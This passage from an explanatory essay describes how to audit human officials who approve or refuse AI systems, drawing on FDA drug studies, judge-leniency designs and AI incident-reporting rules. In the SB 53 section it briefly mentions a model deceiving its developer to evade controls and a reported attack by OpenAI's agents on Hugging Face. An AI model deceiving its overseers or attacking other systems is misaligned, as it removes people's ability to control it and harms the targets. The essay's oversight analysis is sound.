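A quicker check is to look at approvals made just before a deadline, which Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) linked to safety problems in drugs. A reviewer's opposition may be a less useful signal. Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023), in *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, studied 174 drugs that the FDA approved from 2011 to 2015. Surprisingly, the agency later took safety action on 38 percent of the 42 drugs that reviewers had disagreed about, against 62 percent of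 the rest.

The disputed drugs may not have been safer. The study counted new warnings, safety communications and withdrawals as safety actions, but the disputed drugs more often carried the FDA's most serious warning from the start (48 percent against 31 percent), which left less for the agency to add later. An audit of AI approvals would make the same mistake if it counted the agency's corrections, because an agency that never looked for problems would have no corrections to count. The audit should count harm to users, such as urgent claims that waited too long.

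### Follow refused systems that run elsewhere

If another agency, state or country uses a system that the signer refused, its results can help show whether the refusal was too cautious. Researchers compared American and British drugs in this way. The signer's agency can make the comparison easier by requiring every supplier to report where else its system runs and how it performs there. The comparison is fair only if the other user runs the same version on similar people with similar safeguards.

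### A worked audit

Suppose an agency received 200 requests and refused 40. The public gains 10 from a good system and loses 90 from a bad one, so approving a system is worthwhile only if its chance of failure is below 10 percent. Ten of the 160 approved systems failed, or about 6 percent. That average is below the threshold, but when the auditor splits the approved systems into groups, some groups have failure rates above it.

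| Group | Systems | Failures | Failure rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest approvals | 120 | 2 | 1.7% | 0.2% to 5.9% |
| Weakest approvals | 40 | 8 | 20% | 9% to 36% |
| Refused, running elsewhere | 30 | 1 | 3.3% | 0.1% to 17% |
| Refused, running nowhere | 10 | Unknown | Unknown | |

The refused systems failed at a third of the threshold rate, which suggests over-caution, but the weakest approvals failed at twice the threshold rate, which suggests laxity. A signer can be both too cautious and too lax if she sorts cases badly. For example, she might refuse any system that could attract press coverage and approve systems that look routine without reading the file.

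The systems the approver signed off brought the public a net gain of 600, because 150 good systems gained 10 each and 10 failures lost 90 each. If she had refused the 40 weakest and approved the 30 that now run elsewhere, the gain would have been 1,200. A heavier penalty would make her refuse more systems, and a lighter one fewer, but neither would help her identify which to refuse. She needs better test reports, or an adviser who knows which features predict failure.

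The samples are too small to be sure of this. If the refused systems had a 10 percent failure rate, an auditor would see one failure or none among 30 about 18 percent of the time. If the weakest approvals had a 10 percent rate, eight or more failures among 40 would turn up only about 4 percent of the time. The audit is therefore better evidence of laxity than of over-caution. If the observed failure rate among refused systems stayed at 3.3 percent, the agency would need to follow about 90 of them before the range of plausible rates fell entirely below 10 percent.

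If three of the ten refused systems that aren't in use anywhere would have failed, the refused group's failure rate would be four in 40, exactly the threshold. Suppliers may have dropped those ten because they were the worst.

### Compare signers who get similar files by chance

An agency can learn more when it assigns files to reviewers at random. Economists use this method to study judges, patent examiners and loan officers, and *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains it. In the paper's simplest example, a coin toss sends each patent application to either a tough examiner or a lenient one. The two groups of applications are alike on average, so any later difference between them must come from the examiners' decisions.

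Suppose two signers each receive 100 files by lottery. The strict one approves 70, of which 3 fail, and the lenient one approves 90, of which 9 fail. A refused system counts as no failure because it can't fail inside the agency. The lenient signer made 20 more approvals and had 6 more failures, so the files on which the two differ fail about 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for all the lenient signer's approvals. With only one extra failure, that 30 percent would have been 5 percent, and the strict signer would have been the one in error, for refusing too much.

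A real audit needs more files than this. With 100 files each, the 30 percent could be anywhere from zero to about 65 percent, and with 400 each the range is still roughly 12 to 48 percent. Spreading the files over many signers also distorts the measure of leniency. If a signer handles only five files, one very strong application makes that signer look lenient, so measured leniency partly reflects the quality of the applications. Goldsmith-Pinkham and his co-authors fix this by calculating a decision-maker's leniency for each case from the other cases. They applied this correction to earlier research on start-ups and confirmed that winning a patent leads to more patents later, but the size of the effect changed.

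The method also assumes that signers affect results only by approving or refusing. If the strict signer also demands weekly checks, those checks will reduce failures among the systems she approves and make her colleague look laxer than he is. The method further assumes that the lenient signer would, at least on average, approve whatever the strict one would, which fails if one signer fears security breaches and the other fears unfair rankings. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of these assumptions and applies it to court data. The test rejected the method for robbery, drug selling and drug possession cases.

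The comparison provides no information about files that every signer would refuse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) identifies the assumptions needed to fill in the missing results for those files exactly, and concludes that these assumptions are too strong.

Few sign-off regimes assign files to signers at random, and in the US military, teams look for an official who will approve theirs. An agency could assign each file to a randomly chosen qualified signer, or send a random tenth of its files to a second signer who can't see the first decision. The second option is cheaper and shows how often signers disagree, but not which signer was right.

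### Compare decisions before and after a change

An auditor can compare the same office before and after a new liability rule or a public scandal. The approval rate alone is a bad measure, because applicants also react to the change. Suppose an office approves 160 of 200 requests before a scandal and 100 of 120 after it. The rate rises from 80 to 83 percent, although the office approves 60 fewer systems. Teams may have stopped proposing doubtful systems, or given up on good ones.

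The auditor also needs to compare the office with a similar one whose rules did not change, since a budget cut could have the same effect as a rule change. Even then, several changes may happen at once, as they did in Italy in 2020.

If approvals do fall, the panel that ranks old files can help explain why. The change probably improved decisions if the office now refuses files that the panel ranks as weak, but it mostly frightened signers if the office refuses strong and weak files alike. Asking signers to decide old cases again as an exercise would test their judgement but not their fear, because nothing happens to them if they are wrong.

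### Where the tests break down

An agency that has approved 160 systems without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 1.9 percent, almost 20 times a threshold of 0.1 percent. For rare catastrophes, auditors therefore have to study near misses and check whether anyone ran a test that could have revealed the danger.

A supplier may update a model a month after approval, so the version that fails may be one that nobody signed for. Updates can also make a good refusal look bad. If the signer lists a system's faults when she refuses it, and the supplier fixes them before selling it elsewhere, its later success is partly due to her. Logging version numbers lets the auditor check whether the version that failed or succeeded is the one the signer reviewed.

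**Unreported failures.** In the worked audit, if staff noticed only half of the failures among the weakest approvals, the failure rate would appear to be 10 percent and the signer's caution exactly right. Offices with the poorest monitoring will therefore tend to have the best records. The only good remedy is to inspect a random sample of approved systems.

An agency that uses the record of approved systems to predict how refused ones would have performed can misjudge them when the two groups differ. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which results anyone can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. It also notes that lenders who test a credit-scoring algorithm only on approved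 applicants get a misleading picture of its accuracy across all applicants.

### What AI records contain

The US government's inventory of its own AI, which excludes the Defense Department, is the largest public record of this kind. For 2025, civilian agencies reported about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. (OMB is the White House budget office.) Part of the rise came from NASA, whose total went from 18 to 425 mainly because it reported research projects it had previously left out. Anyone comparing totals before and after a rule change would mistake this change in reporting for an increase in approvals.

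OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lists every field that agencies report. For each use, they give its purpose, supplier, stage and start date, and whether it has an authorization to operate. For fully deployed high-impact uses, they also report whether they carried out the required safeguards. No field covers the approving official, the date of the request, the estimated chance of failure, or any incident.

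Refusals are almost invisible in the inventories. If an agency listed a project one year and then refused it, the project appears as "retired" in the next inventory, and the agency may drop it after that. About 9 percent of the 2025 uses, or some 320, were retired, but the inventory doesn't show which of them failed, which a signer refused, and which ran out of money. A project that an agency proposed and refused between two inventories never appears at all. Some agencies also don't keep the identification numbers that would let a researcher follow a system from year to year.

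The inventory is more useful for finding weak approvals. It includes 110 uses that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that agencies decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Those uses were not subject to the extra safeguards, so an auditor could start with them, or with the waiver summaries that agencies publish. The auditor would still have to find out separately whether anything went wrong.

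The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of advanced AI models to report only the most serious failures. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if somebody is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, in which nobody was reported hurt, would probably qualify only under the deception rule, and even that could be disputed.

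The incident reporting form requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. It does not have to include who approved the release or how risky they thought it was. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and outsiders will see only an annual summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Developers must publish a report on each new model they release, so outsiders can count approvals, but developers need not report models they shelve.

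ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. Singer and colleagues, who are friendlier to the law, also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York requires reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The version of the FRONTIER Act described in *Congress moves at tech pace* would override all three states' laws on incident reporting.

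| What the tests need | US federal AI inventory | California's SB 53 | FDA drug records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Yes | Yes, from reports on new models | Yes |
| Refusals and reasons | No | No | Mostly, with interruptions |
| Length of delay | No | No | Yes |
| Name of the signer | No | No | Yes, for approvals |
| Signer's estimate of the risk | No | Only summaries of the company's assessments | No |
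| Failures after approval | No | Only the gravest, and not individually | Warnings and withdrawals |

OMB could fill most of the gaps in its inventory by adding the date of each request, the decision and its reasons, the estimated chance of failure, and the outcome a year later. It would also need to keep refused and retired systems on the list. Publishing signers' names next to failures would bring them more blame and might make them more timid. Identifying signers by code number instead would let researchers compare them without exposing anyone to the press.
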